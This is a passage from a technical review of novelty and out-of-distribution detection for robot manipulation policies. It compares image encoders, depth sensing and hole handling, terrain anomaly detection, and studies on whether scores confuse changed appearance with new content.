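The other property describes the spread within each class. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances of the within-class covariance matrix, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep downward slope means a few directions hold most of the variation. The product of the local dimensionality and this slope predicted the ranking of the networks well, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85 for the plain Mahalanobis distance (1 would be perfect agreement). Networks with a product close to zero missed the fewest novel images.

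They explain this by saying that the two properties compensate for each other. With few local directions the classes must be compact, which they equate with a steep slope, and with many directions a shallower slope is enough. This only partly fits the measurements. By their explanation, a network with both few local directions and a shallow slope should do badly, but its product would be especially close to zero. The correlation also comes from just 22 networks, and they found the product after examining many other measures.

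The later conference version, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz), uses the same two quantities and calls performance "highly representation-dependent". Both quantities need only familiar data, which would be convenient for robots. But task phases would have to serve as the classes, and a correlation found on photographs might not hold for task phases.

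### DINOv2 against CLIP on similar categories

Zhao and colleagues compared the encoders on finer distinctions. They treated 1,000 random categories from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as familiar. They drew one set of novel images from another 1,000 random categories and a second, fine-grained set from categories closely related to the familiar ones. Familiar images are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of novel images mistaken for familiar ones.

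| Encoder and score | Random new categories | Closely related categories |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 8.16% | 17.23% |
| CLIP, learned negative prompts | 9.87% | 29.87% |
| Ordinary ImageNet network, nearest neighbours | 15.01% | 33.24% |
| DINOv2, energy | 50.23% | 64.13% |
| CLIP, energy | 57.43% | 65.12% |

On the closely related categories, DINOv2 missed 17.23% of novel images, compared with 29.87% for LSN, the best CLIP-based method. But the two methods also used different scoring rules. LSN learns text prompts for what an image does *not* show, whereas the DINOv2 method used a nearest-neighbour score. When both encoders used the energy score, the difference was one percentage point. The AUROCs of the two leading methods were also close, at 0.964 and 0.958, so most of DINOv2's advantage lies in the hardest novel images.

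Their ImageNet experiment is better evidence about the encoders. They tried four scoring rules, including nearest neighbours, for each network of the CLIP family and reported the best result. SigLIP still missed 54.2% of novel images on average over four collections, while DINOv2 with nearest neighbours missed 29.3%. On two harder collections, ImageNet-O and NINCO, they report an average miss rate of only 8.9% for DINOv2. That average allows at most 17.8% on NINCO, which is difficult to reconcile with the 42.4% that Janiak and colleagues measured there for DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis distance.

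All of these images are photographs of objects that no robot is acting on. If an encoder can distinguish two similar bird species, that is some evidence that it could tell a towel from a T-shirt, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a towel corner slipping out of the gripper.

### Does a policy's encoder ignore the right changes?

The argument for scoring the policy's own features is that its encoder learns to discard whatever doesn't affect the action, so harmless changes shouldn't raise the score. But the encoder may also discard the information needed to detect a new hazard. A small model shows when each argument holds.

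Suppose that the correct action depends only on the position *u* of the towel's corner. Let *v* be the brightness of the lamp, and let *w* be 1 if scissors lie on the towel and 0 otherwise. The encoder outputs one number,

*z* = *u* + ε*v* + η*w*,

and the policy calculates its action from *z*. If brightness varies in the demonstrations independently of the corner's position, any nonzero ε adds error to the action, and training pushes ε towards zero. The encoder then ignores brightness, as the argument promises.

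If every demonstration has the same brightness, ε*v* is a constant that the rest of the policy can subtract. Changing ε then does not reduce the training loss, and different light the next morning can shift *z* a long way. The encoder learns to ignore only the irrelevant changes that appear in its training data.

The scissors are a worse case because they appear in no demonstration, so *w* is always 0 and the value of η never affects the training error. Whether the scissors change the feature depends on the value η had before training. Many training methods also shrink unused weights, which would make the scissors harder to detect. If η is close to zero, the monitor raises no alarm and the policy folds the scissors into the towel, because the monitor and the policy rely on the same feature.

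A real network uses the same weights for many visual patterns, so the scissors would probably disturb the features somewhat. Starting from DINOv2 or SigLIP also gives η a more useful initial value than random weights would, though fine-tuning may reduce that advantage. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, it missed slightly more novel images in three of four collections. It improved clearly on the fourth, which lowered the average miss rate from 29.3% to 28.3%.

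### Three encoders on a box-closing robot

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) compared novelty scores based on features from a policy's own encoder, CLIP and ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The scores served as baselines for Sentinel, the paper's own monitor, which checks whether planned actions are consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. In a simulated task, two mobile robot arms had 24 seconds to close the three lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts with boxes of familiar sizes and in 41% with boxes outside the range of its 50 demonstrations.

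For each encoder, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between each observation and the observations from 50 successful rollouts with familiar boxes. They kept a running total of these distances during each rollout and raised an alarm when it passed the 95th percentile of the totals from the successful rollouts. When they scored one of those 50 rollouts, they left its own frames out of the reference data, because including them would have made its total artificially low.

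| | Policy encoder | CLIP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar boxes: failures detected | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar boxes: successes flagged | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar boxes: failures detected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar boxes: successes flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean time to alarm in failures, familiar boxes | 16.3 s | 15.7 s | 17.9 s |
| Mean time to alarm in failures, unfamiliar boxes | 1.6 s | 8.2 s | 15.5 s |

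With unfamiliar boxes, every score flagged every rollout, successful or not. Sentinel's action-consistency check detected 99% of the failures on these boxes and flagged only 7% of the successes. Agia and colleagues conclude that the feature scores don't distinguish an unusual state from a failing policy, and that they aren't "policy aware". The same is true of scores that use the policy's own encoder.

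The alarm times suggest how much each encoder responded to the size of the box. Each encoder's threshold is the same in both conditions, so an alarm in half the time means the total score grew about twice as fast. By this rough measure, the average distance rose by 15% for ResNet-18, nearly doubled for CLIP and grew tenfold for the policy encoder. These ratios are imprecise because there were few failures with familiar boxes. Still, a rise of around 15% was apparently enough for ResNet-18 to flag every success. When scores are added up, a small but constant change in the scene can count as much as a brief, large one.

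The test shows that a policy can adapt to a relevant change while its features look thoroughly novel. The policy encoder's quick alarms don't prove that training on actions made it more sensitive, because it processed 3D point clouds while CLIP and ResNet-18 processed images. Agia and colleagues chose point clouds because a 5% change in an object's size may hardly show in an image. The alarms also don't refute the argument that policy features ignore irrelevant change, since the bigger box was a relevant change that required different movements.

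The feature-based score did well on another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into position. The unfamiliar blocks again differed in size and shape, but in this task unusual observations coincided with failure.

Agia and colleagues kept the Mahalanobis distance because it was more stable than scores based on the 1, 5 or 10 most similar observations. Greater stability does not mean that it detects more failures, and O'Mahoney and Havoutis later found that nearest-neighbour scores performed better on all their tasks. Agia's 2026 thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, repeats the box-closing results and the conclusion about them.

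### Good for control is not the same as good for detection

One way to choose an encoder is by the success rate of the policy that uses it. In HIVE-Bench, the policy with CLIP features succeeded in 11.4% of attempts on the kitchen tasks, the lowest rate among the 20 encoders. The rate was 13.7% with SigLIP, 29.1% with its successor SigLIP2 and 32.3% with DINOv2. On a second set of 12 tasks, the rates were 21.3% with CLIP, 28.4% with SigLIP, 44.2% with SigLIP2 and 49.4% with DINOv2.

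These numbers don't measure novelty detection, where results could differ because a policy learns which parts of the features to use. If the position of the towel's corner is encoded in one weak direction, training can amplify it and suppress a strong direction for brightness. A nearest-neighbour distance isn't trained this way, so it may respond mostly to brightness. Even for control, the ranking depended on the setting, with a rank correlation of only 0.43 between the two sets of tasks. Liang and colleagues also tested many measurements of the features themselves and found none reliable enough to replace running the policy.

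Features that help control can hinder detection. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents with CLIP and DINOv2 encoders and tested them with a new table texture or in bad weather. Agents tended to cope best when their encoder's output changed little as the image was disturbed. Features that stay the same in fog therefore help a driving policy, but a monitor can't use them to detect fog.

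In the driving task used by Jones and colleagues, the agent with a frozen CLIP encoder did clearly worst, which they attribute to missing spatial detail. But that agent received a single summary vector per image, while the DINOv2 agents received all 256 patch vectors, so the poor result may be due as much to pooling as to CLIP. To choose features for a monitor, engineers would do better to record ordinary rollouts, harmless changes and staged hazards on their own robot, then run each candidate encoder over the same frames with the same score.

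## What does the depth stream add?

A depth stream adds the shape of the scene, which a colour image shows only indirectly and which hardly changes with the light. In the main early robot study, adding depth and surface normals to colour raised a terrain monitor's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.95. The benefit depends on how engineers turn depth into features, because networks trained on colour photographs represent depth poorly. Depth images also have gaps, and a gap can raise a novelty score more than a new object does.

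### What a depth frame contains

Each pixel of a depth frame holds a distance. Many robot cameras measure it by stereo. They find the same spot in two images taken from slightly different positions and calculate the distance from how far the spot shifts between them. If the camera finds no match, the pixel is a *hole* and usually gets the value 0.

Stereo matching tends to fail on blank surfaces, which have no features to match, and on shiny ones, whose reflections differ between the two views. Cameras that time or triangulate their own projected light have trouble with dark surfaces, which reflect little of it. An object can also be too close or too far away to measure. At an object's edge, the camera may blend the object with its background and report "flying pixels" at depths between the two. Glass can leave a hole in the depth image, but as *MIR-Depth* (2026) notes, it can also produce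 a plausible reading from the surface behind it.

Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured these errors over 706 remote-controlled episodes with a robot arm. For the short-range camera on the wrist, the noise σ at distance *d* followed

σ(*d*) = 0.35 mm × (*d* / 20 cm)^1.79,

so doubling the distance multiplied the noise by about 3.5. At typical working distances, the wrist camera's noise was only 0.19 mm, but 16.4% of its pixels were holes. A second camera, mounted further away, had 2.86 mm of noise and 2.1% holes. The more precise camera therefore had about eight times as many holes.

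### Why holes can outweigh new geometry

If a camera is 300 mm above a table and an autoencoder always rebuilds the bare table, a box 30 mm high gives a squared error of 30² = 900 mm² at each pixel it covers. A hole in the depth image, stored as 0, gives 300² = 90,000 mm² per pixel, a hundred times as much. A box covering 5% of the image adds 45 mm² to the average error, while a rise of two percentage points in the share of holes, as might happen when the arm moves, adds 1,800 mm².

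Learned policies show a similar imbalance. Rasool and colleagues trained policies in simulation on depth images without holes, then degraded the images. Noise at 20 times the measured level changed the success rate by at most about one percentage point. Holes in 2% of pixels cut it by 11 to 28 points, depending on the image encoder.

Policies trained on depth frames with holes, at the wrist camera's usual rate, hardly used depth. When Rasool and colleagues swapped in the depth map from a different scene, these policies' success on a cube-picking task fell by at most 2.4 points, compared with 8 to 33 points for policies trained without holes. A monitor that scores the combined features of a policy trained with holes might therefore miss new geometry, although the study didn't examine the features themselves.

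Filling the holes from the nearest valid pixel and marking every pixel as valid restored most of the benefit of depth. This is good for control but risky for a monitor, because the filling may hide an obstacle. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) warns that an invented surface can be more hazardous than a measurement marked as unreliable. Engineers could score the filled depth and keep the map of holes as a separate signal.

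A score can also be designed to respond to gaps in a scan. In *Beyond Frontiers*, Kumbar, Raundhal and Krishna (2026) trained an autoencoder to repair damaged 3D scans of houses, and used the size of each point's correction to decide where a robot should look next. On a wheeled robot in their laboratory, the score flagged half-scanned chairs, partitions and walls, but responded only weakly to other mobile robots, which were not in the training scans. This suits exploration, where the robot needs to look again at half-scanned surfaces, but not a hazard alarm, which should respond more strongly to unfamiliar objects than to incomplete scans of familiar ones. The score is also rescaled so that the most unusual point always gets 1, which puts at least one point above the 0.5 threshold even in a completely familiar room.

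### Turning depth into features

The easiest way to use depth is to treat the depth map as a grey image and run it through a network trained on colour photographs. The clearest test comes from factory inspection. *Back to the Feature* (Horwitz and Hoshen, 2022) compares different kinds of features, using a nearest-neighbour score on small regions, across over 4,000 scans of products such as bagels, cable fittings and tyres, each with a matching colour image. The table gives the AUROC for telling defective items from good ones.

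| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colour, network trained on ImageNet | 0.785 |
| Depth as an image, network trained on ImageNet | 0.637 |
| Raw depth values | 0.528 |
| PointNeXt, a learned point-cloud network | 0.587 |
| FPFH, a hand-designed shape descriptor | 0.753 |
| Colour and FPFH together | 0.865 |

FPFH describes each point by a histogram of how the surface directions around it vary, so rotating the object leaves the description unchanged. Horwitz and Hoshen consider this invariance the main reason for its success. The learned point-cloud network, which lacks this invariance, did worse than the photograph network. Colour and shape also revealed different defects. A hole in a chocolate-chip cookie looks like another chip in the colour image but is obvious in 3D, whereas a stain is visible only in the colour image.

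Another option is to train a network on depth itself. Large collections of industrial depth maps don't exist, so Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2023), in *Cheating Depth*, generated smooth random surfaces and varied their relief and average distance. Trained on these surfaces, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.978 on the same products, using colour and depth. Training it on grey photographs instead lowered the AUROC to 0.900. Depth maps evidently differ from photographs in ways that matter for detection, perhaps because a dent changes the depth values only slightly. On a second, computer-generated dataset, most defects were also visible in colour, and adding depth raised the AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.909.

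Larger depth encoders now exist. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from DINOv2 and trained it on about three million pairs of colour and depth images. The network has to predict the complete depth map from the colour image and partial depth data, including in areas the sensor failed to measure. The trained network helped a robot hand grasp glassware and shiny bowls. A monitor could score its features, but where the sensor measured nothing, those features are based on the colour image, so they aren't independent evidence about shape.

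Engineers can also calculate *surface normals*, the directions in which surfaces face, from neighbouring depth values. A flat floor has a different depth in each row of the image but the same normal everywhere, so a network doesn't have to learn that the floor's pixels belong to one surface.

### One score or two

A monitor can compute one score from the colour and depth features together, or score each stream separately and combine the results. The first method can detect an unusual pairing of familiar colour and depth features. For example, a walking robot's training data might include flat asphalt and tall grass that it pushed through. A concrete wall has the colour of asphalt and the upright shape of grass, so only the pairing is new.

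To put numbers on this, let *a* measure how grey a patch is and *b* how flat it is, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19.

Asphalt at (1, 1) scores 1.05 and the wall at (1, −1) scores 20. Both are only one standard deviation from the mean on each measure, so scoring the measures separately wouldn't distinguish them.

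If the streams are combined early, one can mask the other. Shadows make colour vary strongly from pixel to pixel while depth barely varies, so a network that minimises one squared error over both mostly learns colour. Zavrtanik and colleagues encoded the streams separately and merged them only for detection. With a shared encoder, the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.958, and giving depth errors ten times the weight recovered only part of the drop. *Dual-Branch Reconstruction Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection with RGB-D Data* (Bi, Li and Luo, 2023) also reconstructs the two streams separately, then uses a small module to weight them so that whichever stream has changed can dominate.

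According to *A Survey on RGB, 3D, and Multimodal Approaches* (2024), combining only the final results keeps the streams from interfering with each other but ignores how they interact. An operator can also see which stream caused the alarm. But if each stream flags 5% of ordinary frames, the two together can flag up to 10%.

### The terrain study

*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* is the most thorough early test on robot data. Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter tried to learn what safe ground looks like without making a robot fall. An operator steered the four-legged robot ANYmal through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. Software located every foothold in the camera images and cut out a 32 by 32 pixel patch around it, which gave 10,000 examples of safe ground without hand labelling.

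The test data came from a search-and-rescue training site and a different camera model. The robot walked roughly the same route in sunshine, in rain, on wet ground, at twilight and past a controlled fire. Each walk provided about 500 safe patches, and Wellhausen and colleagues labelled 500 unsafe ones by hand.

The comparison covered an autoencoder, a normalizing flow on encoder features, and Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place familiar patches near a fixed point and scores each patch by its distance from that point. The inputs were colour, depth, surface normals and a version of depth split into horizontal distance and height. The table gives AUROCs in sunshine for one version of each detector. Each of these versions started from an encoder pretrained as an autoencoder.

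| Input | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Flow on fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.390 | 0.706 | 0.643 |
| Depth | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Colour and depth | 0.639 | 0.718 | 0.846 |
| Depth and normals | 0.928 | 0.623 | 0.901 |
| Colour and normals | 0.929 | 0.534 | 0.931 |
| Colour, distance/height and normals | 0.945 | 0.623 | 0.951 |

With colour alone, the autoencoder did worse than chance, meaning it tended to reconstruct unsafe patches better than safe ones. Asphalt and concrete walls have similar textures, and only their geometry separates them. Adding colour to depth lowered the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.761 to 0.639. Wellhausen and colleagues say that adding colour to any set of geometric inputs improves performance, but this holds for the flow on fixed features and not for the autoencoder.

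Surface normals made more difference than the choice between the autoencoder and the flow. With the best inputs, the two models' AUROCs differed by only 0.006, less than the flow's variation between training runs. The flow also needed its encoder frozen. When the encoder kept training with the flow, the AUROC on depth alone dropped to 0.311, even though the model assigned its training data a higher probability. Wellhausen and colleagues suspect that an encoder can make features more probable by discarding part of the input.

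The paper also reports a stricter measure than AUROC for the flow on colour and plain depth, which had an AUROC of 0.846 rather than 0.951. At a threshold that let 5% of unsafe patches pass as safe, this flow accepted only 43% of the safe ones, so a robot using it would have refused more than half of the ground it could walk on.

The test under other conditions also used this colour-and-depth flow, so it doesn't show how well the best model performs in rain or twilight. Wellhausen and colleagues cut the training set to 500 patches, then added 500 at a time from sunshine, rain and twilight. The AUROC rose in every condition, most in rain. At the strict threshold, adding rain and twilight patches improved the results for sunny scenes more than adding sunny patches did. The monitor classified fire and smoke as unsafe without training on either. All of these tests were offline, so no robot used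 the scores to choose its path.

### Since the terrain study

In later work on ANYmal, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues computed their reconstruction score from camera image features. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a review covering 3D data in general, finds little research on outdoor laser scanners and no dedicated benchmark. Researchers often paste foreign objects into existing driving scans, so a detector may respond to the wrong point density rather than the object. The review also criticises most methods for ignoring how sparse laser scans are and how often objects hide one another.

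As of late 2026, no published study appears to score a separate depth stream on a real robot arm or household robot. The nearest result is a simulated box-closing test by Agia and colleagues, in which a score on the policy's point-cloud features flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. They also tested a real robot that pushed a chair, but reported results for it only from action-based monitors and a vision-language model.

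### A dimmed lamp and a drinking glass

Dimming the lamp over a towel-folding robot changes the colour features but not the towel's shape. With separate scores, the colour score rises and the depth score stays low, which suggests that only the appearance has changed. A single score on the combined features would rise without showing which stream had changed. Lighting can still raise both scores, because strong reflections create new holes in the depth image.

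A green towel would produce the same pattern. A low depth score is therefore evidence that the shape is familiar, but it doesn't show that the policy can handle the colour.

A drinking glass on the towel is harder to detect. The colour image mostly shows the cloth behind it, with a few highlights and a faint outline. The glass may leave a hole in the depth image, but one more hole won't stand out if a sixth of every ordinary frame is already missing. Filling the hole from neighbouring pixels would replace the glass with the towel's depth values.

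The hole's position and persistence are more informative than its size. *FRA-NBV* (2026), a method for scanning reflective objects, takes several depth images from the same position. It keeps only connected regions where depth is repeatedly missing, then discards those that are probably just out of range. A monitor could apply the same test and compare the remaining holes with those in the demonstrations. But if the camera measures the towel through the glass, the depth frame has no hole and is the same as it would be without the glass.

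## Do the scores tell a changed appearance from a new situation?

A high novelty score usually doesn't show whether a scene merely looks different or contains something new. In tests on photographs, common scores often rank a familiar object in an unusual style as more novel than an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph. The evidence from robots is more limited, because the closest study changed how the images looked but not what the robot had to do.

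### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

Early benchmarks compared ordinary images of familiar classes with images of new classes, which usually came from a different source. A detector could therefore do well by responding to differences in style between the sources. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) exposed this weakness by adding images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. They counted these images as familiar and called the task full-spectrum detection.

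In one test, Yang and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and used letters in a similar black-and-white style as novel images. The largest softmax probability separated MNIST digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.888. They then added 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection and 26,032 photographs of house numbers to the images counted as familiar. The AUROC fell to 0.325, far below chance.

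The AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so these two results imply a value *a* for the added digits alone. The 10,000 MNIST test digits make up 22% of the familiar images and the added digits 78%:

0.325 = 0.22 × 0.888 + 0.78 × *a*, so *a* ≈ 0.17.

If both tests used the same network and the same letters, then the detector scored a letter as more familiar than a digit in a new style in about five of every six pairs. The energy score did even worse in the full-spectrum test, with an AUROC of 0.255. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.791, but Yang and colleagues had tuned it on 1,000 of the letters.

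They also built a score from the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer outputs, which reflect style but hardly any content. On the original test, without the added digits, this style score separated digits from letters almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), so a detector could pass that test without recognising digits.

Their remedy was to subtract style from the full score:

log *p*(all features) − log *p*(style features).

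This raised the AUROC for letters in the full-spectrum test to 0.967. The AUROC averaged only 0.697 against textures, everyday objects and scenes, where style is a useful clue. On a robot, the subtraction could also hide a dirty lens.

Zhang and colleagues later extended full-spectrum detection to ImageNet, adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs to the familiar images. All the methods they tested did much worse on this task than on the standard one. Training the classifier on altered images often improved results on both tasks.

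### New objects in ordinary photographs

The opposite test needs images with new content in a familiar style. *ImageNet-OOD* provides 31,807 such images from 637 classes, taken from the larger collection that includes the commonly used ImageNet photographs. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand, leaving out easily confused pairs such as violin and viola. They tested nine scores on 13 classifiers.

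The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing these new classes from four kinds of familiar image. "Renditions" are artworks, toys and other depictions of familiar objects.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
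| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

The nearest-neighbour score was higher for a photograph of a new object than for a sketch of a familiar one in only 26% of pairs. A threshold low enough to catch most of the new objects would therefore flag most of the sketches too.

A sketch may be further from a photograph than one object is from another, so the researchers used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its closest ImageNet photograph. At similar distances, energy and two other recent scores still responded more strongly to renditions than to new classes.

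Smaller changes also affected the scores. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the correct answer. But the energy score ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images before the zoom and only 83.7% after it.

The researchers also ran the scores on networks with random weights. Such weights contain no information about the training data, so every AUROC should have been about 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.5 for new classes, but blurred images tended to score as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the response to appearance evidently comes from the network's structure rather than its training.

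All 13 trained classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers in CLIP and DINOv2. The rankings might differ with those encoders. Sketches are also a more drastic change in appearance than most robots will encounter.

### Are distance scores answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better scoring rule will not solve the problem. A distance score measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. People want to know whether the image comes from a different distribution, and the features may not contain the information needed to determine this.

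For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Even when the features record a difference, irrelevant feature directions can obscure it. Li and colleagues looked for the number of principal components that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC on each set of novel images. Dropping the rest raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the novel images to choose the components, and the best components for one set made detection worse on others.

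They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images to estimate the error that no score could remove. They call the classifier's error, 1 minus its AUROC, "irreducible". On the new classes from *ImageNet-OOD*, this error was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2 network.

The word "irreducible" is too strong for this experiment, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. In the toy training set used earlier, no flat boundary separates the novel point (0, 0) from the four points around it, so a linear classifier would have an AUROC of 0.5, but a nearest-neighbour distance picks out (0, 0) easily. The error also depends on the encoder, because a different network, or a depth stream, may preserve a difference that the first network discards.

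Li and colleagues make a similar argument against density models. Suppose that familiar values follow a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 and novel values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. An inaccurate model centred far below 0 ranks them from lowest to highest, which gives 0.92. Li and colleagues likewise found that as they replaced the Mahalanobis covariance step by step with the identity matrix in real image features, the density model fitted the familiar data less well but detected novel images better.

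The best reply is that the inaccurate model wins only because the novel values happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the accurate model's would stay at 0.86. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* is novel rises with the ratio

*p*(*x* | novel) / *p*(*x* | familiar).

A density score estimates only the density of familiar inputs, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It still ranks inputs correctly if novel inputs are spread evenly over the feature space, a reasonable starting assumption when engineers can't predict what those inputs will be.

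Engineers can record a robot's normal work under changes they know to be harmless, such as different lamps, different towel colours and small shifts in camera position, and add those frames to the reference data. This lowers the novelty score for similar changes without requiring any examples of hazards. However, a hazard may alter the features in the same way, as when smoke dims the picture, and so also receive a low score.

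Li and colleagues also argue that models should cope with harmless changes in appearance instead of flagging them. That is a good goal, but many policies haven't reached it. With the green towel, for example, a warning would have been useful even though only the colour had changed.

### Corrupted images in a simulated robot study

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested novelty scores on π0.5 in VLABench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They altered the camera images in four ways:

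- random noise
- a colour shift that could turn the hue by up to 108 degrees
- blur
- three black squares at random positions in every frame.

None of these alterations changes the task. They began a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a rollout, and the policy had to continue with the altered images. The experiment included 3,600 altered rollouts and 300 normal ones across six tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the detectors on three of the tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits.

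They computed a score at every *replan*, when the policy generates its next series of actions, and used the highest score in each rollout to predict whether that rollout would fail. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Detector | Replan, fitted tasks | Replan, held-out tasks | Rollout, fitted tasks | Rollout, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |
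| Variational autoencoder | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| Task progress | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| Network trained on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |

The Mahalanobis distance has the highest AUROC per replan on the fitted tasks and the lowest per rollout, probably because the positive cases differ. A positive rollout is one that fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't define a positive replan, but it is probably one made after the images were altered. If so, the per-replan AUROC of 0.986 means that the distance detects altered images very well. But an altered rollout that succeeds is a negative case, so a high score for it counts as a mistake.

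They don't report how many altered rollouts succeeded, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for harmless alterations.

Bhardwaj and colleagues say they trained every detector on both normal and altered data from the three fitted tasks. A Mahalanobis distance usually needs only normal data, and they don't explain how they used the altered data for it. If the altered data influenced the fit, 0.986 overstates how well a monitor would detect an alteration that was absent from its training data.

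Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the drop from fitted to held-out tasks as memorisation. They say the held-out tasks lie outside the policy's training distribution, but all six tasks are among the ten on which the policy was fine-tuned. The held-out tasks were therefore new only to the detector. A normal frame from one of them has content that is missing from the reference data, which raises its score and makes altered frames harder to distinguish.

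The same recordings could address the main question more directly. Comparing scores for normal frames from held-out tasks, where only the content is new, with scores for altered frames from fitted tasks, where only the appearance has changed, would show which kind of change affects the distance more. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Their own detector doesn't measure novelty. It estimates from the policy's internal features what fraction of the task remains, then subtracts the fraction that should remain at time *t*:

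*V*(*t*) = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − *t* / expected duration).

*V* rises when progress stalls. It predicted failure better than the Mahalanobis distance, but partly because a failed rollout can get a high score simply by lasting longer. In a rollout that lasts 1.5 times the expected duration, *V* reaches at least 0.5 even if the task is estimated to be finished. A high AUROC per rollout therefore doesn't show that the detector gives an early warning.

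In a second experiment, the progress signal's per-replan AUROC was 0.994 for blur and 0.938 for noise, but only 0.802 for black squares and 0.750 for the colour shift. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the policy could still act sensibly under the last two. That fits a separate test in which a colour shift caused OpenVLA no failures in 100 episodes. They don't break down the Mahalanobis distance results by alteration, so it isn't clear whether the distance also rose less under the two milder ones.

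### Real lamps and real cameras

Digital corruption only approximates the effects of real lamps and cameras. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, producing 202,000 photographs.

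The novelty scores ranged from clearly familiar to clearly novel, even though the content of the photographs never changed. Giving all the photographs the same label would therefore produce many errors, either false alarms (if the label is "familiar") or misses (if it is "novel"). Baek and colleagues preferred to label each photograph by whether the classifier still gave the correct answer. By that measure, the largest softmax probability was among the better scores. ViM, a newer score that combines features with class outputs, was among the worst, although it was the best at detecting new classes.

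ViM scored photographs as more familiar when the camera settings pushed the classifier's accuracy towards zero. Some of those settings probably made the pictures almost entirely black or entirely white. Müller and Hein found that the plain Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness with blank images.

The camera's settings affected accuracy more than the lamps did. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps changed the accuracy of four classifiers by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. With fixed settings, the largest change was 18.2 points. Automatic exposure may therefore keep a robot's monitor from detecting some changes in lighting. But the lamps probably had less effect here than they would on a real towel, because a screen emits its own light.

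Novelty scores can also help correct for bad lighting. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2024), in *Making the Flow Glow*, fitted a normalizing flow to the features of an object detector and calculated how strongly the flow's density estimate depends on each pixel. This gradient tends to be large in unfamiliar regions, so it shows where the problem is. Their system searches for camera settings that make the gradient small in regions where the detector finds possible objects.

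The test used a camera on a robot arm above a cluttered table, in a darkened room with a bright lamp pointing up at the camera. Over 83 viewpoints, the object detector made 114 correct detections with the system, 71 with an earlier version that optimised one score for the whole image, and 42 with automatic exposure. Even the best result is low, since eight objects and 83 viewpoints allow up to 664 detections. The robot didn't pick anything up, and the search was slow because it needed many pictures.

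The experiment shows that a change of appearance can be a real problem with its own remedy. It also suggests a check for a monitor, though Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues didn't test it. When the score rises, the robot could adjust the exposure and take another picture. If the score then falls, lighting was the likely cause, and if it stays high, new content becomes more likely.

### Scoring a description of the scene

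Another approach is to remove appearance before computing the score. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) does this in a system called AESOP. A language model converts written descriptions of the robot's surroundings to feature vectors. The simplest novelty score compares the vector for a new description with its nearest neighbour from normal operation.

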